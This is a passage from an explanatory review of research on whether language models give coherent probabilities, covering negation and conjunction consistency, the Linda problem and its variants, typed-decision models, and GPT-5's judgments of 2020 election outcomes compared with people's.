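If the judge uses the same *N* for every event, the adjustment keeps average judgments in the right order, so it never makes "A and B" seem more probable than A on average. The order can reverse if the judge draws fewer samples for the compound event:

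| Event | Underlying probability | Samples | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 10 | 0.083 + 0.083 = 0.167 |
| A and B | 0.08 | 4 | 0.053 + 0.167 = 0.220 |

With only four samples, the prior pulls the smaller probability further towards the middle. The judge then rates "A and B" as more likely than A, although the underlying probabilities are in the right order.

The link to language models is speculative. Zhu and Griffiths argue that predicting the next token amounts to averaging over possible hidden causes of the text, weighted by how well each fits the prompt, which resembles combining evidence with a prior. Their argument assumes, roughly, that the order of the data doesn't matter, which they concede may not hold for tokens. Nobody has observed a model drawing the *N* samples. Their data also can't distinguish their theory from a rival one that predicts the same pattern,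 in which random noise corrupts the samples and there is no prior.

### More specific and more general claims

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, collected 517 uncertain claims, each with a negated, a more specific and a more general version. One claim is that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. GPT-4o wrote the claims, and the researchers checked them by hand. The table shows results for five of their seven models when asked directly for a probability:

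| Model | Specific version got less | General version got more | Statement and negation off by over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.0% | 74.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.7% | 77.1% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.8% | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0% | 74.8% | 76.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 45.2% | 51.5% | 66.2% |

Asking the models to think step by step made little difference. The results in the first two columns look worse than they are because Freedman and Toni count a tie as a failure. A model that gives 70% to both versions of a claim hasn't broken any rule of probability, and models that often give round numbers will produce many ties. Ties don't affect the third column, where even GPT-4o was off by more than 10 points on most claims.

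*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) applies a similar rule to confidence in answers. It compares two-step questions, of the form "Where was the director of this film born?", with the second step alone, in which the prompt names the director. Anyone who can answer the full question can also answer the second step, so confidence should be at least as high there. For a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, confidence, measured as the agreement among 16 answers, was lower on the second step for 31% of questions.

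Some of these cases may be coherent. Suppose the model assigns a high probability to Bob being the director and to Bob having been born in Paris, but the director is really Alice, for whom it assigns no birthplace a high probability. Its confidence will be high on the full question and low once the prompt names Alice. The model is wrong about the director, but its probabilities are consistent with each other. With only 16 answers per question, chance will also produce some reversals.

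The same model's stated confidence broke the rule on only 4.9% of questions, but mainly because nearly all its figures were extreme. A model that gives 100% for both steps passes the test. This model failed badly on competing answers. When Matta and colleagues added up its stated confidence over all the different answers it gave to a question, the total differed from 1 by about 5 on average. A model can therefore look coherent on one rule just because its confidence hardly varies.

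### Ten linked questions for Jev and Qwen

Coherence matters especially for typed-decision models, which answer a declared yes/no or multiple-choice question with a probability instead of text, so that software can act on the answer. TypeSafe released one called Jev in September 2026. Later that month, in *Beyond calibration*, Keyi Li, Yihao He and Quanyi Li compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model that they ran without reasoning. Their paper has the same short title as the 2022 paper on grouping loss.

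The test had 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies. For 100 items, the labels were that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For the other 60, they were that passages from a medical paper answer a research question with yes, with no, or inconclusively. The researchers asked three questions about each label: whether it applies, whether it does *not* apply, and whether one of the other two applies. In addition to these nine questions, they asked which label applies.

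The 160 items give 480 pairs of a statement and its negation:

| | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "Yes" to both (pairs) | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both (pairs) | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Errors above 0.1 were less common in Qwen's stated probabilities than in Jev's, but Qwen's were much larger. Qwen's stated probabilities were also crude, with 70% of them either 0.05 or 0.95. Its two sets of figures erred in opposite directions, so part of the incoherence comes from how the probabilities were obtained rather than from the model.

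*Beyond calibration* also tests several other explanations for the gap between Jev and Qwen's token probabilities:

| Possible explanation | Check | Jev | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's answers vary between runs | Average two runs of Jev | 0.063 | 0.293 |
| Answers near 0 or 1 leave less room for error | Keep pairs where both systems gave the statement a similar probability | 0.028 | 0.257 |
| Double negatives such as "not contradiction" cause confusion | Drop the labels that mean something is false | 0.057 | 0.385 |
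| Qwen's probability goes to words other than "yes" and "no" | Keep answers with at least 80% on those words | 0.064 | 0.292 |

None of these explains the gap. Random variation alone doesn't explain Jev's own incoherence either, since it would produce an average violation of only about 0.013.

Each system also makes a characteristic error. Because exactly one of the three labels applies, the average probability of "the label is X" has to be one third, and the average for its negation has to be two thirds. We can compare these targets with the two systems and with a Bayesian sampler that uses *N* = 5 and *b* = 1, values chosen here to match Jev's first figure:

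| Question | Coherent average | Sampler | Jev | Qwen, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it X? | 0.333 | 0.381 | 0.380 | 0.238 |
| Is it not X? | 0.667 | 0.619 | 0.674 | 0.498 |
| Is it one of the other two? | 0.667 | 0.619 | 0.624 | 0.435 |

Jev gives single labels too much probability. Its three separate probabilities add up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. The sampler reproduces this excess and the shortfall on "one of the other two", but not the answers to the negated question. With these settings, the sampler also can't produce a figure below 14% or above 86%, while some of Jev's answers were 1% or 99%. The partial match is therefore weak evidence that Jev works like the sampler. Jev's errors were largest when its probabilities were near the middle of the range. The sum of a pair was off by 0.142 on average when Jev gave the statement between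 30% and 70%, and by 0.018 when it gave the statement 10% or less, or 90% or more.

Qwen's token probabilities are too low on all three questions, especially for statements that a label doesn't apply. On average, it gave "the label is entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" only 0.42, though the two should add up to 1. Even when it gave a label a probability near 0, it could still fail to give the negation a high one. The sampler can't explain the low probabilities, because it always pushes the sum of three alternatives above 1, and Qwen's sum was 0.71.

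The comparison covers only one language model, with reasoning turned off. In another test that *Beyond calibration* cites, GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to almost exactly 1. The researchers also didn't test paraphrases. "Not X" and "one of the other two" mean the same thing here, yet Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its sums differed from 1. Some of the apparent trouble with logic may therefore be sensitivity to wording.

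Imel and Qi did include paraphrases in their test of three small open models. They wrote 24 situations with exactly two outcomes, such as a red or a blue token, so that either outcome could be stated without the word "not". Switching to the opposite outcome caused a mismatch two to ten times as large as paraphrasing did. For these models, at least, a general sensitivity to wording doesn't explain the incoherence.

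### Asking one question at a time or all together

Andrews and Sarkar measured the guaranteed profit for 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model saw 60 days of a share's returns and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in a particular one of four ranges, or in a combination of them. The average profit per dollar staked ranged from $0.002 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to $0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, more than the $0.15 from the pair of 0.7 and 0.6. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

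In further tests, the coherence of gpt-oss-120b's probabilities depended strongly on the prompt. When the model got all 14 events in a single prompt, the guaranteed profit fell almost to the level that rounding alone would cause. Irrelevant remarks made the probabilities less coherent. The worst, including a note that the user's "gut says the probability is around 70%", raised incoherence about tenfold, and even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% raised it. Random variation wasn't the main cause of the incoherence, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

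Asking questions together doesn't help every system. Sending Jev all ten questions in one request left its average violation at 0.064.

Software often splits a decision into stages, which relies on a model's probabilities for broad and narrow categories being consistent. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested this consistency with Jev and Laya, an open typed-decision model with about 421 million parameters. One of the three question sets contains requests to an assistant, sorted into ten domains with 15 intents each. The probability of a domain should equal the sum of the probabilities of its intents.

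Joy measured the mismatch as half the sum of the differences over all domains. If a model gave two domains 70% and 30% when asked directly, but its probabilities for the intents in those domains added up to 40% and 60%, the mismatch would be 0.3. Across the three question sets, the average mismatch was 0.22 to 0.35 for Jev and 0.42 to 0.69 for Laya.

The mismatch changes which answer the software picks. Joy also multiplied each domain's probability by the probability of each intent within that domain, then chose the intent with the highest product. Compared with asking about all 150 intents at once, this two-stage method lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 points and raised Laya's by 21.3. Neither result isolates the effect of the stages, because the staged questions also had different instructions and fewer options. Laya also rescales its probabilities by an amount that depends on the number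 of options, which could cause part of its mismatch.

### Coherent probabilities from a model's activations

A model's activations might contain more coherent probabilities than its text does. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tested this in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, using questions about dice, where the true probabilities are known. For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B for the chance of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die and, separately, for the chance of rolling anything else.

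They trained a small network to compress the activations for each question into ten numbers and then rebuild the activations from those numbers. They also trained it to rebuild the activations for the opposite question after flipping the sign of the first number. This encourages the network to store whatever distinguishes an event from its opposite in the first number. They read this number as log odds, the logarithm of the probability of the event divided by the probability of its opposite. Flipping the sign therefore always gives two probabilities that add up to 1. For example, log odds of 1.39 mean 80%, and log odds of −1.39 mean 20%. The training used neither the true probabilities nor the model's own answers.

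On 480 new questions and their opposites, the results were:

| Method | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ask separately | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Ask separately, then divide each answer by the sum | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Read from the activations | 0.038 | 0.101 |
| Ask both in one prompt, with written reasoning | About 0 | 0.07 |

The probabilities from the activations were more coherent than the written answers but no more accurate. Dividing the written answers by their sum did as well without access to the model's internals, though it requires asking both questions. The best results came from written answers, and the accuracy figures don't support Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that a model may lose critical information when it writes a probability down. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar. The distance from 1 fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on the training questions,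 but accuracy did not improve.

### Coherence and calibration

Coherent probabilities can be wrong, like a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails for a fair coin. They can also carry no information about the item being labeled. A system that gave one third to "the label is X" and two thirds to "the label is not X" for every item would pass every check in *Beyond calibration*.

Average calibration can also hide incoherence, as it did with the two bent coins. Qwen's stated probabilities for "the label is X" averaged 0.342, close to the correct one third, yet the sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. Testing only one question format can also hide a problem. Jev's multiple-choice probabilities always add up to 1, so a calibration test on those alone can't show that its separate yes/no probabilities add up to more than 1. The two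 formats' probabilities for the same label differed by 0.091 on average, so a threshold set with one format may not suit the other.

A coherence test can sometimes reveal miscalibration without an answer key. "The label is X" is true for exactly one label in three, so the probabilities given to it should average 0.333. Jev's average is 0.380, which is 4.7 points too high whichever labels are correct.

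Reducing calibration error doesn't necessarily restore coherence. Matta and colleagues found mixed results. Preference training of a Llama model reduced calibration error a little but made its confidence on two-step questions 15% less consistent with its confidence on the separate steps. Step-by-step reasoning in a smaller Llama model reduced calibration error by 22% and improved this consistency by 41%. The researchers nevertheless conclude that common ways of reducing calibration error leave violations of coherence unchanged.

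Making a model's probabilities coherent can guarantee a better score whether the claim is true or false. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6, they sum to 1.3. Subtracting half of the excess from each gives 0.55 and 0.45. This improves the average Brier score of the two answers from 0.225 to 0.2025 if the claim is true, and from 0.325 to 0.3025 if it is false. Dividing each probability by their sum does not guarantee an improvement. For example, it turns 0.1 and 0.3 into 0.25 and 0.75, which worsens the score from 0.45 to 0.56 if the claim is true.

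The corrected probability is guaranteed to score at least as well as the two answers do on average, but it can score worse than the better one. If the claim is true, the original 0.7 scores 0.09, while the corrected 0.55 scores a worse 0.20. Imel and Qi tested the correction in simulations where models repeatedly revised their probabilities after being shown those of their neighbours. The correction lowered the average Brier score over the two wordings, but by the last round it beat the better wording for only one of the three models.

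## Do language models commit the conjunction fallacy, and why?

Language models commit the conjunction fallacy, but how often depends heavily on the wording. Some models answer the best-known test correctly but fail when researchers change its details. When GPT-5 estimated the chances of election results, it made the error in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people.

### The Linda problem

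The best-known test is a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and social justice and joined antinuclear protests. Is it more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement? By the conjunction rule, "bank teller" must be at least as probable as the other answer. In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman reported that 85% of 142 students chose the feminist bank teller.

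They also tried other wordings, other questions and other people:

| Task | Share of answers with the error |
|---|---|
| Choose between the two statements about Linda | 85% |
| The same, but with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose which statement about Linda to bet on | 56% |
| Doctors rank a patient's likely symptoms, alone and in pairs | 91% |
| Estimate what percentage of men in a survey have had a heart attack, and what percentage are over 55 and have had one | 65% |
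| The same, but "how many of 100 men" | 25% |

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the fallacy to representativeness, which means judging how probable something is by how well it matches a mental picture. Linda sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller, so adding "feminist" improves the match even though it lowers the probability. Asking how many men out of 100 fit each description reduces the error because it makes people think of one group inside another.

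### A puzzle that models have read about

Binz and Schulz (2023) gave the Linda problem to GPT-3, a model from 2020, in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*. The model chose the feminist bank teller, as most people do. Binz and Schulz warned that the puzzle might have been in GPT-3's training text.

Books and websites usually print the puzzle with the popular wrong answer and an explanation of the right one. A model that chooses the feminist bank teller may be repeating the popular answer, and one that chooses the bank teller may be repeating the explanation. Because this makes either answer hard to interpret, researchers alter the puzzle.

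Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made trivially easy versions of 97 famous puzzles. In the Linda problem, they added "She is active in the feminist movement" to the description and removed the bank job from the longer option. The choice was now between "bank teller" and "active in the feminist movement", the second of which was already given in the description. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 still answered "bank teller", and it named Tversky and Kahneman, stated the conjunction rule and explained why people get the classic puzzle wrong. This is the reverse of the conjunction fallacy, since o1 applied the rule to a question that contained no conjunction.

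Over all 97 puzzles, o1 got 86.7% of the originals right but only 59.8% of the easy versions. Its successor o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. These drops overstate the problem because the puzzle writers had instructions to check that large models failed the easy versions and to try again if the models solved them. Malek and colleagues also moved 64 of the easy puzzles to new settings with the same logic. All nine models they tested did better on these, which suggests that the resemblance to a famous puzzle had misled them. But the procedure kept only rewritten puzzles that the model rewriting them could solve, which favored higher scores. The clearest evidence of recall is that o1's answer discusses options that weren't in the question.

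### Details that fit and details that don't

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, changed the detail that the longer option adds. In one example, Kai is a community leader who wants to preserve his Pacific Islander heritage. The model has to say whether Kai is more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker who takes part in cultural preservation groups. In the altered version, the longer option is a law enforcement worker who learns the ukulele. The shorter option is correct in both versions.

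They compared 400 problems that had a fitting detail with the same problems after a switch to an irrelevant one. The table shows how many of the 400 each model got right in only one of the two versions:

| Model | No examples: right only with irrelevant detail | No examples: right only with fitting detail | Three examples: right only with irrelevant detail | Three examples: right only with fitting detail |
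|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 160 | 4 | 132 | 12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 357 | 7 | 38 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 360 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 241 | 17 | 140 | 9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 321 | 10 | 26 | 18 |

Without examples, GPT-4o failed at least 90% of the problems with a fitting detail. It succeeded when the detail was irrelevant, but a model that picks the more plausible sentence would also choose the shorter option there, so this success doesn't show that GPT-4o was using the conjunction rule. After three solved examples, it got nearly everything right, so it could apply the rule but didn't until the examples showed what kind of question this was.

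Models also did better on conjunction problems about a celebrity when the researchers replaced the celebrity with an unknown person such as "Lauren". One of the original problems asks whether it is more likely that the first show of Taylor Swift's next tour is a flop, or that the show is a flop but the tour sells over a million tickets.

Jiang and colleagues also report that changing "Linda" to "Bob" made every model less accurate. The change was in a solved example placed before the question, and it involved much more than the name. Bob is a keen cyclist who cares about the environment and may work for a renewable energy company. The right answer also comes first in the Linda example but second in the Bob example. Most of the paper's problem templates put the right answer first, so unless the researchers shuffled the options, a model that copied the position of the example's answer would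 do better after the Linda example. The result is therefore weak evidence that models depend on the name.

### Replacing the words with codes

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2024) wrote a puzzle that models were less likely to have seen. A woman with long hair and a colourful coat sits reading in a café. Is she more likely to be an artist, or an artist who likes to read? Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, gave this puzzle to four models, then replaced the key words with codes, so that the options became "X is b321" and "X is b321 who likes to 4l5i". In one version, they told the models what kind of thing each code stood for, such as a hobby.

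| Right answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words (20 tries) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Codes with neutral descriptions (10 tries) | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Codes without descriptions (10 tries) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

With the original wording, Gemini declined to choose 19 times out of 20, and the other three models always chose the artist who likes to read. This mistake is small. If the woman has a 20% chance of being an artist, and 95% of artists who read in cafés like to read, she has a 19% chance of being an artist who likes to read.

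The codes helped overall, but GPT-4 did well only with the descriptions and Gemini only without them. The coded prompts still included statements about which codes might be linked, such as the hobby and what X was doing. Two reasoning models did better on the original wording. Gemini 2 Flash Thinking was right ten times out of ten, and o3-mini six times.

### Jev, right 500 times and wrong 500 times

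*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested the typed-decision model Jev. Jev answered the original conjunction problem correctly in all 500 runs and an edited version incorrectly in all 500. On the original, it gave the right option an average probability of 90%. On the edited version, it gave the wrong option a probability above 97%, so a program that acts on answers with a probability above 95% would have acted on the wrong answer every time.

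In both the original and edited versions, one option gives a person's occupation, and the other gives the same occupation and adds that the person belongs to an activist group. The researchers don't print the new wording, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the name, the occupation, the group or the phrasing made the difference.

Jev's answers also vary little between runs of the same puzzle, so 500 runs of each are effectively a comparison between two puzzles. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more puzzles and again ran each one 500 times. Jev was wrong in 54% of the runs. It got eleven puzzles right every time and nine wrong every time, and in two others its answer depended entirely on the order of the options. The researchers varied how plausible the added detail was, which might explain why Jev got some puzzles right and others wrong, but they don't report the results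 by plausibility.

### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

A model's choice between two options shows which one it prefers, but not how large its error is. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked for numerical probabilities instead. They repeated an experiment in which Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues asked Americans, shortly before the 2020 election, how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win certain states.

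GPT-5 played 553 of these people, one at a time. In each prompt, the researchers gave the person's age, gender, education and home state, and told the model to give first impressions as if the result were unknown. It then answered 78 questions, starting with six about single states, such as Biden winning Ohio. The rest were about combinations, such as Biden winning Ohio and Missouri, or Biden winning Ohio or Missouri. To imitate human memory, the researchers let the model see only its seven most recent questions and answers.

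They looked for conjunction errors and the matching disjunction error, which is judging "A or B" less probable than at least one of A and B. A double error is judging "A and B" more probable than both A and B, or "A or B" less probable than both.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" judgments with an error | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those that were double errors | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "Or" judgments with an error | 57.5% | 18.7% |
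| Share of those that were double errors | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average distance from 1: an event plus its opposite | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average distance from 1: the four possible results in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| Correlation between "and" errors and "or" errors | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Knowing the real election result doesn't seem to explain GPT-5's better performance. In a version about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates, its error rates were even lower, at 12.9% for "and" and 14.7% for "or". In the main test it also favoured Trump in Georgia, which Biden won.

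The memory limit does help explain why the two candidates' chances in each state summed to nearly 100. The six single-state questions came first and all fit in the model's memory of seven. When the model estimated Biden's chance in Ohio after Trump's, Trump's figure was still in memory, and the model could subtract it from 100. The nearly perfect sums therefore don't show that the model's separate judgments agree. The errors appeared in the questions about combinations, most of which the model answered after the single-state figures had dropped out of memory.

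### Why "and" errors and "or" errors rise together

Imannezhad and colleagues interpret the correlation of 0.97 as a sign that one mechanism causes both kinds of error. Ordinary probability theory offers a simple candidate. "A or B" is false exactly when "not A and not B" is true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1:

P(A or B) = 1 − P(not A and not B)

Suppose GPT-5's answers always obeyed this rule, and that P(A) and P(not A) also added up to 1. Then

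P(A) − P(A or B) = P(not A and not B) − P(not A).

The left side is the size of an "or" error, and the right side is the size of an "and" error about the opposite events. For example, GPT-5 gave Biden about a 32% chance in Ohio and a 9% chance in Missouri. If it gave him an 11% chance of winning both, that would be an "and" error of 2 points, since 11% is 2 points more than his chance in Missouri alone. By the rule, Trump's chance of winning at least one of the two states would then be 89%, which is 2 points too low because his chance in Missouri alone is 91%.

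The opposite of a Trump win is a Biden win, and the questions cover every combination of the two candidates, so each "and" error would pair with an "or" error of the same size. Each simulated person's average "and" error would then equal their average "or" error, and the correlation between the two would be exactly 1, whatever caused the "and" errors.

The published results don't establish that GPT-5 followed this rule. The researchers checked whether its judgments for a single event and its opposite add up to 1, and whether the four "and" judgments about two states do. Neither check involves an "or" judgment, so a model could pass both and still answer 50% to every "or" question. The error rates of 18.8% and 18.7% are nearly equal, as the rule predicts. The rates for 2028 were 12.9% and 14.7%, so the rule didn't hold exactly there, though a discrepancy of one point is enough to create or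 remove an error. Adding up the relevant pairs of answers would show whether GPT-5 followed the rule.

A second rule would produce the same correlation. If the model calculated P(A or B) as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), then "A or B" would fall below A by as much as "A and B" exceeded B. With the figures above, Biden's chance of winning at least one of the two states would be 32 + 9 − 11 = 30%, which is 2 points below his chance of winning Ohio.

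Part of the correlation may also come from combining two groups. About half the simulated people answered questions about Ohio, Missouri and Michigan, and the rest answered questions about Georgia, Montana and Nevada. Error rates differed clearly between the two sets of states. If one set produced more errors of both kinds, the pooled data would show a correlation even if there were none within either set.

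### Quantum models and random variation

Imannezhad and colleagues compare GPT-5's errors with a quantum model of judgment. Such models use the mathematics of quantum physics without implying that anything physical in a brain or computer is quantum. They represent a person's state of mind and each possible answer as arrows. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between its arrow and the state-of-mind arrow. Considering one question turns the state-of-mind arrow towards the answer, which changes the probabilities of the answers to the next question.

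Suppose a person's state of mind after reading about Linda is an arrow 20° from "feminist" and 80° from "bank teller". The probability of "feminist" is then cos² 20°, or 88%, and that of "bank teller" is cos² 80°, or 3%. To judge both together, the person considers the likelier one first, which turns the arrow to "feminist". That is 60° from "bank teller", so the joint probability is 0.88 × cos² 60°, or 22%. This is far more than the 3% for "bank teller" alone, but it can never exceed the 88% for "feminist", because the second step multiplies that figure by at most 1. The model therefore allows single errors, where the joint probability exceeds one of the separate probabilities, but not double errors, where it exceeds both. This matches GPT-5's results. A later version of the model adds random noise and allows double errors, which fits people's judgments better.

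The quantum model also calculates the probability of "A or B" as 1 minus the probability of "not A, then not B". It predicts a correlation between the two kinds of error because of the same link between "and" and "or" as before, and any other theory that includes this link predicts the correlation too. GPT-5's correlation is therefore poor evidence for quantum models in particular. Imannezhad and colleagues themselves warn that the correlation could result from GPT-5 making so few errors.

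Small random variations could also produce single errors without double ones. GPT-5 gave Biden about a 32% chance of winning Ohio and 70% of winning Michigan. If he won Ohio he would almost certainly win Michigan, so a sensible figure for winning both is about 31%. If the answers vary by about 2 points each time the model is asked, the figure for both states will be above the figure for Ohio roughly 30% of the time, but almost never above the figure for Michigan. Such variation would explain why the errors appeared once the model could no longer see its earlier answers, and the link between "and" and "or" could produce the correlation.

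Random variation can't explain the Linda-type failures, because it would make a model choose the longer option about half the time at most. GPT-4o failed at least 360 of 400 problems where the added detail fit the description, and Jev failed all 500 runs of the edited problem.

The Bayesian sampler, which pulls every judgment towards 50%, doesn't fit GPT-5 either. With ten samples and one imaginary sample on each side, it would make the probabilities of the four possible results in two states add up to 1.17 on average, but GPT-5's sums differed from 1 by only 0.001. The sampler also can't fully account for people, whose sums differed from 1 by 1.25 on average. Even if it pulled all four answers to 50%, their sum would differ from 1 by only 1.

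Another theory from psychology is that people average the two single probabilities instead of multiplying them. For Biden in Ohio and Missouri, averaging gives about 20%. The average of two unequal numbers is always above the lower one, so a model that averaged would commit the fallacy almost every time, far more often than GPT-5 did.

### Stereotypes, recognition and conversation

Representativeness explains the results of Jiang and colleagues well, because most of GPT-4o's answers changed when only the fit between the added detail and the story was changed. A language model could learn to judge by fit from text in which people's jobs and interests match their descriptions. Adding words to a description can raise a measure of fit, such as the geometric mean of the words' probabilities, while lowering the probability of the whole description. For example, two words with probabilities of 0.2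 and 0.05 have a product of 0.01 and a geometric mean of 0.10. Adding two more likely words, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, lowers the product to 0.004 but raises the mean to 0.25. None of these experiments measured whether models choose options by such a measure.

Stereotypes can't be the whole explanation, because some models still made the error when codes replaced the words. Gemini's stated reason for one such choice was that the extra code suggested a more specific detail and so was more likely. Chadimová and colleagues conclude that Gemini misunderstood the conjunction rule itself. It may have treated a longer, more informative answer as a better one.

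Recognizing a known puzzle explains o1's recital and could explain Jev's perfect score on the original problem. But Jev also solved eleven new puzzles in every run, so it doesn't depend entirely on having seen a puzzle before.

The remaining explanation is that people interpret the options as they would in conversation. A listener offered "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may assume that the first means "bank teller and not a feminist", because it would be odd for a speaker to offer two options when one includes the other. Suppose that 5 of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and 4 of those 5 are feminists. A listener who makes this assumption compares the 4 feminist tellers with the 1 other teller, rather than with all 5, and is therefore right to choose "bank teller and feminist".

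This reading also predicts that irrelevant details will reduce the error. Few law enforcement workers learn the ukulele, so "law enforcement worker who doesn't learn the ukulele" is more probable than one who does. Comparing fitting details with irrelevant ones therefore can't distinguish a conversational reading from representativeness.

The GPT-5 study can test whether a conversational reading explains the model's errors, because it asked about single states first, with no longer option beside them. If GPT-5 had interpreted "Biden wins Ohio" as "Biden wins Ohio but not Missouri", and the question about Trump in the same way, its probabilities for the two candidates would have added up to less than 100%. They added up to almost exactly 100%, so this reading doesn't explain the errors.

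### Is the longer answer reasonable?

People who defend choosing "feminist bank teller" can say that a helpful listener answers the question the speaker probably meant, and that "more probable" may mean "better supported by the description". Suppose that 2% of all women are bank tellers and 0.4% are feminist bank tellers, while among women like Linda the figures are 1% and 0.8%. The description then halves the chance that Linda is a bank teller and doubles the chance that she is a feminist bank teller. In that sense it supports the longer statement, although the shorter one is still more probable.

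Tversky and Kahneman's other results count against much of this defence. When they ruled out the conversational reading by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of people still made the error. When people had to bet on one of the statements, only the chance of a payout mattered, and 56% still chose the longer one. The drop from 85% suggests that misreading causes some of the errors but not most.

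For a language model, the defence works best in conversation, where a user may well want the more informative answer. It fails when software uses the number as a probability. Suppose a model prices a ticket that pays one dollar if Biden wins Missouri at 9 cents, and one that pays a dollar if he wins both Ohio and Missouri at 11 cents. A trader can buy the first ticket from the model and sell it the second for a certain profit of at least 2 cents, a trade known as a Dutch book. A user who wants the probability can rule out the other reading by asking how likely Biden is to win Missouri "whether or not he wins Ohio".

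### Neglect of base rates and other human biases

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested whether six models show the same biases as people. The models answered as 2,058 Americans who had taken part in 16 classic experiments, and each prompt contained a long profile of one person. Of the 16 effects found in these people, Gemma 4 31B reproduced 5, Qwen 2.5 Max and gpt-oss-120b reproduced 6, DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 reproduced 7, and DeepSeek V4-Flash, the newest DeepSeek model, reproduced 11.

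Only two of the effects appeared in all six models, the Linda effect and false consensus, which is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's views. Each simulated person in the Linda experiment saw only one version, so none compared the two statements. This makes both the conversational reading and recognition of the puzzle less likely explanations. But the models were asked to answer as a particular person would, so they may have been imitating a human error rather than making their own.

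The results were different for base-rate neglect. By Zhang and Ma's criteria, only two of the six models, DeepSeek V4-Flash and gpt-oss-120b, reproduced the human effect. In the classic problem, a psychologist describes a man drawn from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and people estimate the chance that he is an engineer. Some are told that the group has 70 engineers, and others that it has 30. If the description is twice as common among engineers as among lawyers, the right answers are 82% and 46%. People who neglect the base rate give much the same answer for both groups. All six models gave lower figures for the group with 30 engineers. DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen often answered 70% or 30%, which uses the base rate but ignores the description.

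Several other human biases were weak or missing in the models. When people bet repeatedly on an uncertain outcome, many divide their guesses in proportion to the chances instead of always choosing the more likely outcome. Only 30% of the human participants always chose the more likely one, but all the models did. In anchoring experiments, seeing an irrelevant number influences people's estimates of a quantity, such as how many countries are in Africa. Qwen and Gemma gave the correct figure, 54, more than 99% of the time, so the irrelevant number could have little effect on their answers. In a scenario where a vaccine carries a risk of its own, about 45% of people refuse it, while five of the models refused it in 0.2% to 9.4% of cases.

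Zhang and Ma suggest that models avoid a bias when they can recall a fact or apply a rule, but still show biases that depend on what sounds typical. For example, the base-rate problem gives the numbers, while the Linda problem gives only a description. Training that rewards correct answers may also suppress some human errors. Neither idea explains why DeepSeek V4-Flash showed so many more of the effects than the other models.

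Jev, too, resisted most of the other biases that Imperatrice and colleagues tested. It recommended a sentence of 6.2 months in a shoplifting case after reading that two dice had totaled 3, and 6.5 months in the same case when the total was 9. Legal professionals in the original experiment gave 5.3 and 7.8 months. Jev also solved nine short puzzles that have tempting wrong answers, getting each one right in all 500 runs. Three of these were altered versions of known puzzles, so its failure on the edited conjunction problem isn't a general weakness with altered puzzles.

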